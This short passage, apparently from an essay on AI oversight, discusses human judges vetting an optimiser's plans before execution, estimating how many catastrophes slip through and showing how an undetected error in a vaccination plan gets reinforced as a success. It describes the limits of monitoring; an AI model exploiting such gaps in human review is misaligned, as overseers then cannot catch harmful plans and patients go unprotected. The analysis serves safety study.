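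Trainers can turn many irrecoverable failures into recoverable ones by having people judge each plan before anyone carries it out. A bad plan that the evaluator overrates and a judge rejects does no damage and supplies a useful label. If judges caught 99% of the bad plans, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 20 to 0.2, which still leaves an 18% chance of at least one. The 100 experts can assess 100 plans a week, so the optimiser would also have to slow down tenfold for them to keep up.

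Some failures never produce a correction. If the judges miss the minus sign in the vaccination plan, nobody will be able to detect it from the clinic records, so the next round of training will count the plan as a success and teach the evaluator to rate similar plans highly. Restoring an earlier version of the system, as Gleave proposes, can remove what it learned from the mistake, but the patients remain unprotected until somebody discovers the error.
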